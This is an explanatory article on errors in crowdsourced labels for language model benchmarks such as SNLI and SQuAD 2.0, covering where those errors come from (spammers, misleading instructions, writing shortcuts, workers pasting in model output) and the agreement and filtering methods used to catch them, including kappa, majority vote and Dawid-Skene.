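# Crowdsourced annotation errors in language model benchmarks and the filtering methods used to remove them

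## How crowdsourced benchmarks are made and what counts as an error

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with published answers. Researchers give the questions to a model and report the share of its answers that match the published ones. A question and its published answer together form an item, and the published answer is the item's gold label. For many well-known benchmarks, the items were written or the gold labels chosen by crowdworkers, who do small tasks for small payments through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Some of their mistakes remain in the gold labels, so a model can lose a point for a correct answer or gain one for giving the same wrong answer.

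This matters outside research because benchmark scores influence where companies put money and engineering effort, as Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Crowdsourcing is still in use. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of those 100, 53 had used Prolific, 47 had used Mechanical Turk, and 44 had noticed workers submitting text written by a language model.

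### Why researchers turned to crowds

Language researchers used to rely on trained annotators, whose labels were good but slow and expensive to collect. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk could replace them. They used five tasks that already had expert labels: rating the emotions in a headline, rating how similar two words are, judging whether one sentence follows from another, deciding which of two events came first, and choosing the right sense of the word "president" in a passage. Ten workers labelled each item, producing 21,690 labels for $25.82.

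On the emotion task, individual workers' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43 on average, against 0.58 for one expert compared with the others. When workers' ratings were averaged together, it took four workers on average to do as well as one expert. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten fell short for fear. On sentence inference, the majority vote of ten workers matched the expert label 89.7% of the time, slightly below the 91% to 96% at which experts had agreed with one another.

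In the "president" task, the workers' majority differed from the expert label on one of 177 passages, which was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The expert had mislabeled him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose the correct meaning.

Pooling labels works because workers who make a mistake can be outvoted. If each worker gives the right label 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least three out of five will be right about 94% of the time. But if the workers all misread an instruction in the same way, adding more workers doesn't help. Snow and colleagues also tried weighting each worker's votes by how accurate they were on a small set of items with expert labels. Workers who guessed at random got no weight, and those who were reliably wrong got negative weight. This raised accuracy by 4.0% on sentence inference and 3.4% on event ordering.

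All five tasks asked workers to pick an option or enter a number, so the study supports using crowds to label existing text but provides little evidence about asking them to write it. Benchmark builders soon used crowds for both. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, found that most inference benchmarks from 2005 to 2015 were fairly small, while many later ones were far larger, some with more than 100,000 items. Crowds could supply the large amounts of data that neural networks needed.

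### From caption to gold label

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, was one of the first of these large sets. In natural language inference, the reader decides how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. Given the premise, the hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction), or undetermined (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents 570,152 such pairs, about a hundred times as many as any comparable resource had at the time.

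The premises were photo captions from an earlier crowdsourced collection. About 2,500 workers saw these captions without the photos and wrote three new ones for each: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, puppies chasing a stick as possibly true and dogs sitting on a couch as definitely false. This design produced equal numbers of the three labels. Each pair also had a label before anyone had checked it, because the writer had been aiming for one.

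One of these captions was "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella." A worker asked for a sentence that might be true wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella," and the pair entered the corpus with the label neutral.

Bowman and colleagues then sent about a tenth of the pairs, including the umbrella pair, to four more workers each, who saw the two sentences and chose one label. At first the researchers admitted anyone with a good enough approval record on the platform, but in an early batch they found people guessing at random. They deleted that work and from then on used a closed group of about 30 workers they trusted. The four checkers labeled the umbrella pair neutral, entailment, contradiction and neutral. The writer had also labeled it neutral, so neutral got three of the five votes, the minimum for a gold label.

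With five votes and three possible labels, a pair can miss the threshold only if the votes split two, two and one. That happened to about 2% of the checked pairs. The researchers published these pairs with a dash in place of a label and left them out of training and evaluation. All five votes agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. On 6.8%, the majority label differed from the one chosen by the person who wrote the sentence.

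The development and test sets, 10,000 pairs each, contain only checked pairs, so a model's SNLI score is measured against majority labels. Most of the training data, more than half a million pairs, was never checked and has only the label the writer gave it. If these pairs resemble the checked ones, about one in eleven would have failed to get a majority for that label.

In the last step, scoring, the model labels each remaining pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it matches the gold label. It gets no credit for answering "entailment" on the umbrella pair, even though one of the five human voters chose that label. Researchers were still using the corpus this way in 2024, when *Lost in Inference* tested large language models on SNLI's development set and on its successor, MNLI, dropping the MNLI pairs that had no gold label.

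### How researchers measure agreement

Benchmark papers usually report how often annotators gave the same label. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who pick labels at random will still agree some of the time, and they will agree more often if there are few labels or if one label is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Ao is the share of items on which two annotators agree and Ae is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

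κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Kappa divides the agreement two annotators reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio describe an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information.

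| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 utterances, so Ao is 0.70. Ae depends on how often each annotator uses each label. A uses "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the utterances. For "request", the figure is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Ae is the sum, 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means their agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

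Kappa's correction for chance agreement is larger when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose 95% of the utterances are statements. Two annotators who label at random in that proportion will agree 90.5% of the time, so a pair who agree on 90% have a kappa slightly below zero.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. With more than two, researchers often use Fleiss's kappa, which is based on the share of vote pairs on each item that match. SNLI's overall Fleiss's kappa was 0.70. Since its three labels are about equally common, chance agreement is close to one third, and 0.70 corresponds to roughly 80% of vote pairs matching. Contradiction scored highest, at 0.77, and neutral lowest, at 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − Do/De, similarly compares observed disagreement (Do) with expected disagreement (De). It can handle any number of annotators, missing labels,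 and disagreements that differ in severity.

Kept and dropped items can also differ by only one matching pair. Five votes make ten pairs. In the umbrella item, three of the ten match, and the item gets a gold label that looks the same in the data as a unanimous one. In an item that splits two, two and one, only two match, and the item is dropped.

High agreement among annotators still doesn't prove that their labels are right. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses. If witnesses contradict each other, at least one is wrong or the question is a bad one, but if they agree, they may just share a prejudice.

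### Label errors, flawed items and human label variation

When a careful reader disagrees with a gold label, the label may be wrong, the question may be flawed, or both answers may be defensible.

A label error is a wrong gold label on a well-formed item. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, count a label as an error only if the item has one true label and the assigned label differs from it. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give an example from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems that researchers made by varying existing ones. In the problem, someone has 28 cookies, divided equally among 14 bags, and 86 candies. The question is how many bags of cookies the person has. The published answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. Correcting the answer to 14 makes the item usable again.

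A flawed item is one that relabelling cannot fix. SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark, includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer, to test whether a model will decline to answer them. Crowdworkers wrote these questions, and one did so by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Vendrow and colleagues sort flawed items into those that contradict themselves, those with several plausible answers and those that leave out something the solver needs. One school mathematics problem contradicts itself by changing ten cattle stalls to twenty halfway through. Vendrow and colleagues delete flawed items and relabel items where only the answer is wrong. They deleted 27 of 300 SVAMP problems and relabelled three, so correcting answer keys alone would have fixed only a tenth of the faulty problems.

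Human label variation is disagreement in which more than one answer is defensible. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) count differing labels as variation when annotators have valid reasons for them, and count a label chosen for an invalid reason as an error. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. No blanket rule settles this. If readers always assumed a single event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg joining the Supreme Court would contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch, and if they never did, almost nothing would count as a contradiction. Bowman and colleagues started from photo captions partly for this reason, since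 two captions of one photo describe the same scene, and they say that this reduced the problem without removing it.

It is not always clear what counts as an error. Vendrow and colleagues discard questions with two plausible answers, whereas Weber-Genzel and colleagues would want to keep both answers on record. Whether ambiguity is a flaw depends largely on the task. An arithmetic problem should have one answer, so an ambiguous one is flawed, but ordinary sentences often allow two readings, so an inference item that allows two may be valid. Klie and colleagues also describe inconsistencies that appear only when several items are compared. In a corpus of news text with labels for names, "Wimbledon" is labeled a location in one sentence and "miscellaneous" in the headline of the same article. Either label might be defensible alone, but the two are inconsistent. Truong and colleagues also count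 grading faults among their invalid questions. In those cases the question and the gold label can both be fine, but the scoring procedure mishandles a model's response, so a reviewer has to read model outputs to find the fault.

The umbrella item is hard to classify. Neutral is a sensible answer, because a costume need not be a fairy costume. Some people would accept entailment on a looser reading. Contradiction is hard to justify from the caption, and that vote may have been a slip. The published data give only the five labels, N N E C N, without the annotators' reasons.

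## Where the errors come from

Researchers can rarely tell the cause of a single odd vote, like the one for contradiction on the umbrella caption, from that vote alone. They usually infer causes from patterns across many items, such as how one worker answered hundreds of questions, which words recur under the same label, or what workers pasted into a form. These patterns point to four main sources of error. Workers may answer without doing the task, misunderstand it, take shortcuts when they write items, or pass the work to a language model. Benchmarks that reuse older data also inherit its errors.

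### Answering without doing the task

A worker who earns a fixed sum per item can raise their hourly pay by answering items without reading them. Researchers call such workers spammers. Some guess at random, as Bowman and colleagues found in an early batch of SNLI labels. Others give nearly the same answer every time.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SESSIONINTENTBENCH*, published the answer counts of nine workers they excluded for fixed answering. Their benchmark tests whether a model can follow what an online shopper wants while moving from one product to the next. A language model guessed the shopper's intention at each step, and workers on Mechanical Turk answered four kinds of question about the guesses. Three kinds had the options A (yes), B (maybe yes), C (maybe no) and D (no). The other asked whether the shopper would want to see similar or different products, and had only options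 A to C.

| Excluded worker | A | B | C | D | Share of most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 5,540 | 1,950 | 48 | 72% |
| 2 | 3,402 | 1,208 | 437 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3,201 | 719 | 893 | 31 | 66% |
| 4 | 2,113 | 173 | 610 | 28 | 72% |
| 5 | 919 | 221 | 196 | 24 | 68% |
| 6 | 633 | 186 | 135 | 18 | 65% |
| 7 | 466 | 129 | 140 | 5 | 63% |
| 8 | 287 | 32 | 49 | 0 | 78% |
| 9 | 60 | 23 | 14 | 3 | 60% |

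The nine workers gave 24,000 answers, of which 158 were D. Worker 2 chose D once in 5,048 answers. The workers had many occasions to answer no, since the majority label on the three yes-or-no questions in the finished benchmark is C or D about 40% of the time.

None of the nine workers gave the same answer every time. The counts alone can't prove that a worker wasn't reading, since a generous judge could also choose A two times in three. Comparing workers with the majority wouldn't expose a spammer quickly either, because someone who always answered yes would match the final label on 62% of items for the question about intentions and 72% for the question about product comparisons.

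Workers who always give the same answer skew the labels toward that answer, unlike workers who answer at random. Yang and colleagues took the majority of three labels. If three workers label an item with two possible answers and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If one of them is replaced by a worker who tosses a coin, the majority is right 80% of the time, whatever the true answer. If the replacement always says yes instead, the majority is right on 96% of the items whose answer is yes but on only 64% of those whose answer is no. The average is still 80% if the two kinds of item are equally common, but most of the errors label a no as a yes.

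### Misunderstanding the task

Workers who read an item can still get it wrong. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones, with a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood an explanatory paragraph. All participants had platform approval rates above 98%, but about 9% of those whom Xu and Malkin did not suspect of using a language model chose a wrong answer.

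Some errors occur because the item depends on a fact the worker doesn't know. Experts also have gaps in their knowledge, as the mislabeled Egyptian president in Snow and colleagues' study shows, but a worker with a minute per item and no access to the benchmark's designers is less likely to notice one.

Other errors come from the question itself. One question in SessionIntentBench told workers to assume that they valued a certain feature, such as a low price, and asked how likely they were to buy the next product. Option A was that the product "logically and reasonably matches the characteristics I value." Option D was that the worker would not purchase it. Both can be true, because a product can have the right feature and still be something the worker would never buy. After Yang and colleagues reduced the options to yes and no, all three workers agreed on 34.5% of the items for this question,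 compared with 72% for the question about similar or different products. Three workers answering yes or no at random would all agree 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the question being the most subjective of the four, but the overlapping options may also have contributed.

Instructions can also mislead workers who understand them. Most instructions include examples, and imitating an example is the safest way for a worker to produce something the requester will accept. Parmar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, argue that the biases researchers attribute to workers begin in the instructions that the benchmark's designers wrote. They note that some designers have tried to avoid this by giving workers very little information beforehand, to encourage them to use more imagination.

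SNLI's instructions gave workers "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment for a caption about two dogs. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues found that "outdoors" and "animal" were unusually common under SNLI's entailment label. The example may have suggested these words to the workers. But people who want a safe general statement about a photo of dogs in a field might well have chosen them anyway, and SNLI has no comparison group that saw different examples.

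### Shortcuts in writing items

SNLI workers know the label before they write the sentence. To write something definitely false about a photo, a worker can deny what the caption describes or say that the people in it are asleep, and both methods work for almost any caption. A worker with hundreds of captions to get through has good reason to reuse these methods. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody" and "sleeping" were typical of contradiction, and that a classifier could pick the correct SNLI label far more often than chance after reading only the hypothesis.

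Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts. An item with an artifact can have a correct gold label, but a model can reach that label without doing the task, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model can do inference. Some benchmark builders now remove items that a simple classifier gets right, which can change the makeup of the remaining data.

In SQuAD 2.0, one writing shortcut produced both artifacts and wrong labels. Crowdworkers wrote the dataset's 53,775 unanswerable questions (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018, *Know What You Don't Know*). For each paragraph of a Wikipedia article, a worker wrote up to five questions that the paragraph did not answer. The questions had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. The researchers suggested spending seven minutes per paragraph and paid $10.50 an hour, which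 comes to about 84 seconds and 25 cents per question for a worker who wrote all five. They also showed workers the answerable questions about the same paragraph as inspiration.

Editing an answerable question is much quicker than inventing a new one. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 unanswerable questions and found that half involved a small edit. Twenty-one had a swapped name, number or date, 20 had a word replaced with its opposite, and 9 had a negation added or removed. The researchers wanted the unanswerable questions to resemble the answerable ones, so the editing was partly what they had asked for.

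A hurried worker who makes a small edit to a question to make it unanswerable can leave it answerable. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) describes a program that makes the same kinds of edits and lists some of its failures. If a passage says whom Chopin's father married, changing "father" to "mother" in the question leaves it answerable, since the couple is the same. If a passage says that three composers all drew on the traditional music of their homelands, a question about one of them is still answerable after another's name is swapped in.

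Negation is even riskier, because "What isn't X?" literally asks for anything that is not X. Gautam and colleagues had to write a rule for such questions when they asked three annotators to judge whether questions were answerable. One example paragraph says that Cinnamon and Cumin are going out for lunch. Under the rule, "Who isn't Cinnamon?" is answerable because Cumin is a correct answer, but "Where isn't lunch?" is unanswerable because the paragraph names no place.

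The question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" has the same problem. If the passage contains any other figure about Bahrain, that figure is literally a correct answer, but the gold label marks the question as unanswerable. A model is therefore scored as right for declining to answer and wrong for answering the question literally. The worker probably just wanted a question that the passage no longer answered.

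Estimates of how many "unanswerable" questions have answers vary. Rajpurkar and colleagues found 7 in a sample of 100. Gautam and colleagues had three annotators rate another 100 questions, which averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 means unanswerable, so about 17% of the ratings were "answerable." With samples this small, the true rates could easily be 3% to 14% and 11% to 26%, respectively, so chance could explain the difference. The rule about negation could also explain it, as could the fact that Rajpurkar and colleagues were checking their own benchmark. The program's questions scored 0.78, slightly below the workers' 0.83. SQuAD 2.0's development set has 5,945 unanswerable questions, so an error rate of 7% would mean about 400 wrong labels, and 17% about 1,000.

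The negated questions also left a pattern in SQuAD 2.0's training data. About a third of all its questions are unanswerable, but *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that the share is 85% among questions containing "n't" and 89% among those containing "never." In a test from the same paper, researchers added negations to the questions in five benchmarks. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 still gave the original answer less than 3% of the time, compared with 48% to 94% for models trained on the other four. A model could get this result by understanding negation better, or just by learning to decline any question containing "n't" or "never."

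Workers' personal habits affect a benchmark more when few people write it. Geva and colleagues reported in 2019 that models did better on several crowdsourced benchmarks when the input identified the worker who had written each item, and that they often did worse on items by workers who were not in the training data. SQuAD 2.0 had few writers per article by design. Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article, because these people had often misunderstood the task and given up. The training set has about 150 unanswerable questions for each article that has any, and each remaining worker wrote at least 26, so on average no more than five or six people wrote the questions for an article. The rule removed some confused workers, but it also gave the habits of the others more weight.

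### Workers who use language models

Workers paid by the task have an incentive to paste in the output of a language model, which can summarize a page or answer an open question in seconds. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how often this happened. In June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries from 44 workers. They trained a classifier on 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 that ChatGPT had written. The classifier gave each new summary a probability of being model-written.

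The widely quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from applying two cutoffs to these probabilities. Of the 46 summaries, 21 have a probability above 50%, and 15 have one above 98%. The uncertainty from the small sample is wider, from 20% to 61%. Logs of what workers typed and pasted give the classifier some support. Five workers typed their whole summary into the form, and the classifier labeled all five as human.

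Later studies used other platforms, tasks and detection methods. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and others gave a similar summarizing task to 161 workers on Prolific a few weeks after the first study. Xu and Malkin ran their drone survey on both platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in longer passages from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using a model. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study led by Andrew Gordon, a Prolific researcher who used the company's own detection tool on surveys from 13 suppliers of participants.

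| Study | Platform | Task | How researchers detected model use | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Summary of an abstract | Classifier | 33% to 46% of 46 summaries |
| *Prevalence and Prevention* | Prolific, 2023 | Summary of an abstract | Classifier | 33% to 35% of 161 workers |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Five-minute opinion survey | Pasting or admission | 8% of 50 people |
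| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Five-minute opinion survey | Pasting or admission | 84% of 49 people |
| Retraction Watch | Mechanical Turk | Survey | Prolific's tool | About 16% of 400 responses |
| Retraction Watch | Twelve other suppliers | Survey | Prolific's tool | Under 1% of about 4,800 responses |

Of 100 researchers, 44 told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed workers using models, but that figure doesn't belong in this table. It counts researchers who noticed model use at least once, so it could be high even if few workers used models, and it leaves out researchers who didn't look. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had noticed it.

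The estimates differ partly because the tasks differ. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summaries because they are laborious for people and easy for models, so their figures are probably near the high end for 2023. Giving an opinion about drones takes less effort, which may be why Prolific's figure in the 2025 survey is so much lower. None of these studies measured how often workers used a model to choose among fixed labels, which is what most benchmark annotation involves.

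The platform matters too. Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to people with the same minimum approval rate and got 8% on Mechanical Turk and 84% on Prolific. The two platforms had been close in 2023, on the summarizing task. Mechanical Turk may have got worse since, but its later sample was also unusual. About 41% of its participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which can mean that one group was operating many accounts. With only 49 participants, a single such group could account for a large part of the result.

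The studies also looked for different things. Gordon's tool detects software that fills in a survey by itself, so a person who reads the questions and pastes in ChatGPT's answers could pass. The responses it flagged on Mechanical Turk were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots Gordon tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon therefore thinks most of the flagged responses came from the kind of simple scripted bots that have existed for decades. The tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people. But Prolific built it, paid for the study and sells access to participants. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that outside researchers can't check the results because the company hasn't shared the tool.

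Different detectors can give very different results on the same answers. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, used four language models to judge whether answers to seven surveys were AI-written. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so almost any answer flagged in them was a false alarm.

| Detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–24 surveys | Estimated true share in 2023–24 |
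|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6% | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 39% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 56% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 54% | 20% |

The last column corrects for false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of human answers, catches every model-written one, and flags a share p of all answers, the true share of model-written answers is (p − f) / (1 − f). For GPT-4 that is (0.54 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 20%. The correction lowers the range of estimates from 31–56% to 20–32%. It is rough, since no detector catches everything and the false alarm rate differed a lot from one survey to another. Zhang, Katoh and Pei found just 2% in the later surveys using a stricter method, which flagged only answers that closely resembled ones the researchers had generated in advance.

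Most researchers rely on simpler signs. Of the 44 who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen model use, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Only five had used detection software. Evidence is mixed on whether people who use models work faster. In the Prolific summarizing experiments, people who admitted to using a model took about 22% less time than the others. In the drone survey, suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

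Researchers have had partial success in preventing model use. In *Prevalence and Prevention*, Veselovsky and others divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the task. The classifier estimated that 27.6% of workers used a model when there were no restrictions. Asking workers directly not to use one, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, lowered this to 15.9%. Asking them to do their best "in your own words" made almost no difference. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% still used a model. The restriction also exposed another problem, as 29% of the participants gave useless replies such as "yes" to open questions.

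Whether model use lowers quality depends on what the researchers need. Summaries that the classifier attributed to models kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, while human ones kept 31%. In the drone survey, 67% of suspected model users answered the reading question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else was on Prolific, so the comparison is largely between platforms. A clearer effect is that model-written answers resemble one another. On the similarity measure in *Prevalence and Prevention*, summaries classified as model-written scored 46% and human ones 27%.

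### Detecting copied labels without an answer key

A detector that relies on writing style is useless when the worker's whole answer is "B." Comparing answers with a known key works only for items that already have one. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that avoids both problems. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score workers by how well their answers match those of other workers. Plain peer prediction fails here because two workers who copy the same model will match each other closely.

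One way to score workers is to ask a model the same questions, then look for agreement among workers that the model's answers can't explain. Suppose workers label comments as hateful or harmless. Using only the comments that the model labeled harmless, the researcher measures how often each worker agrees with a colleague on the same comment, and how often the worker's label for one comment matches the colleague's label for a different comment. The worker's score is the first rate minus the second.

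Suppose careful readers would call 20% of these comments hateful, and each careful worker gets 90% of them right. Two careful workers agree on the same comment 82% of the time and match on different comments only about 62% of the time, so each scores the difference, about 0.20. A worker who copies the model marks all these comments harmless. The copier matches a careful worker 74% of the time on both the same and different comments, and so scores 0. A worker who guesses at random also scores 0.

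The method depends on careful workers noticing things that the model misses. If the model were right about every comment it called harmless, a careful worker would also label them all harmless and would score the same as a copier. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for subjective questions, where human judgment is the standard. They tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five language models. When the researcher's answers came from the same model that the copiers used, human answers still had more in common with one another than the model's repeated answers did. The cheaters in their experiments were simulated. The method also can't reliably catch workers who combine their own judgment with the model's, for example by answering yes whenever either one does.

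### Independent and shared mistakes

The effect of these errors on the gold labels depends on whether workers make them independently. The earlier figure of 94% accuracy for a majority vote of five workers, each right 80% of the time, holds only if they do.

Suppose instead that a fifth of the items contain a trap, such as a misleading instruction or an ambiguous negation, and that each worker gets 30% of these items right and 92.5% of the others. Each worker is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of five is now right only about 83% of the time. With 25 workers, the majority is right about 80% of the time, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer on the trapped items.

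Random guesses and misclicks are close to independent, so extra votes remove most of the damage. Misleading instructions and badly written questions affect everyone who sees them, so extra votes help less. Errors from fixed answering can be independent or shared. One worker who always says yes can be outvoted, but eight of the nine workers whom Yang and colleagues excluded favored option A, and two such workers among the three on an item would decide its label.

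Copying from language models may be the largest source of shared mistakes, because workers who copy can independently submit the same wrong answer. Suppose five workers label each item, and a third of all workers copy from the same model, which always gives the same answer. Copiers will then be a majority on 21% of items, and the majority label will be the model's answer. At the 8% copying rate that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, this would happen on about 0.5% of items, and at the 84% they found on Mechanical Turk, on about 97%. Those rates come from a survey with open-ended questions, and workers may copy less when they only have to click a label.

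Mistakes that workers share can also make wrong labels look reliable. If a misleading item with two possible answers leads each worker to the wrong one 70% of the time, at least four out of five workers will agree on the wrong answer more than half the time. A rule that keeps items with high agreement will keep those wrong labels.

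## Filtering workers and items by agreement

Benchmark builders usually reduce the votes on each item to one label before release, and many also discard some workers and items. They seldom have an answer key, so they judge workers mainly by how often the workers agree with one another.

### Majority vote

The earlier figure of 94% for a majority of five workers comes from a binomial formula in *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008). The formula assumes that each worker has the same chance of being right on every item, here 80%, and that workers make mistakes independently. The probability of any particular combination of right and wrong votes is then the product of the individual probabilities. The formula adds up these probabilities for every combination in which at least three workers are right.

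| Workers who are right | Possible combinations | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.8⁵ = 0.3277 | 0.3277 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 | 0.4096 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.0205 | 0.2048 |

The totals add up to 0.942. The same calculation gives the majority's accuracy for other numbers of workers and skill levels.

| Each worker's chance of being right | 1 worker | 3 workers | 5 workers | 7 workers | 9 workers |
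|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 73% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 13% | 10% |

Each extra pair of workers helps less than the last. If workers are wrong more often than right, extra workers make the majority worse.

Shared mistakes make the calculation wrong, as the trapped items in the previous section showed, and make the votes look more reliable than they are. If each worker is wrong one time in five and their mistakes are independent, a unanimous vote of five is wrong about once in 1,000 times. If all five make exactly the same mistakes, every vote is unanimous and one in five is wrong.

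Majority voting also ignores differences in skill. Suppose three workers are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Their majority vote is right 80% of the time. Using the best worker alone would be more accurate, but it is hard to find out which worker that is.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Researchers need the right answers to measure a worker's accuracy, and they are collecting votes because they don't have the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way around this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working with patient histories that several doctors had taken, where nobody knew the patient's true answers. Their method gives each worker a confusion table, which records how often the worker chooses each label when the true label is yes, and how often when it is no. It then estimates the labels and the tables in turn:

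1. Start with a rough probability for each item's label, such as the share of votes for it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to fill in each worker's confusion table and the overall share of items with each label.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each item's label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five workers answer yes or no on eight items, and D and E say yes to everything.

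| Items | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 to 7 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The starting probability of yes is 1 for items 1 to 3, 0.4 for items 4 to 7, and 0.6 for item 8. These add up to 5.2 expected yes items, leaving 2.8 expected no items. Worker A said yes only on items 1 to 3, so A's estimated chance of saying yes is 3 / 5.2 = 0.577 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no. Worker C also said yes on item 8, so C's chances are 3.6 / 5.2 = 0.692 and 0.4 / 2.8 = 0.143. For D and E, both chances are 1.

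The new probability for item 8 compares how well each answer explains the five votes. For each answer, the algorithm multiplies the share of items with that label by the chance of each worker's vote:

yes: 0.65 × 0.423 × 0.423 × 0.692 × 1 × 1 = 0.081

no: 0.35 × 1 × 1 × 0.143 × 1 × 1 = 0.050

The probability that item 8 is a yes is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.050), or 62%, so it is still labeled yes after one round. For each of items 4 to 7, the probability of yes has fallen from 40% to 11%. This raises the estimated accuracy of A and B in the next round, so their votes on item 8 count for more.

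| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that item 8 is a yes | 60% | 62% | 39% | 8% | 0.2% |
| A's estimated chance of saying yes to a true yes | | 58% | 74% | 88% | 98% |

The final label for item 8 is no, against a three-to-two majority for yes. D and E never affected the result because their votes multiply both sides by the same number. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that this is true of anyone whose answers don't depend on the true label, such as a worker who says yes to 90% of items without reading them. A worker who is biased but reads the items can still be informative. Someone who is always wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, once the table shows that they are always wrong. But if too many workers are like that, the algorithm can't tell the true labels from their opposites.

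Passonneau and Carpenter give another example in which the majority label is probably wrong. Two workers put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. The third worker recognizes 90% of the items that belong in category 1, so their vote for category 2 is strong evidence against category 1. Category 1 is also rarer, with 20% of items. The probability that the item belongs there is 11%. If the categories were equally common, it would be 34%, and category 2 would still be more likely.

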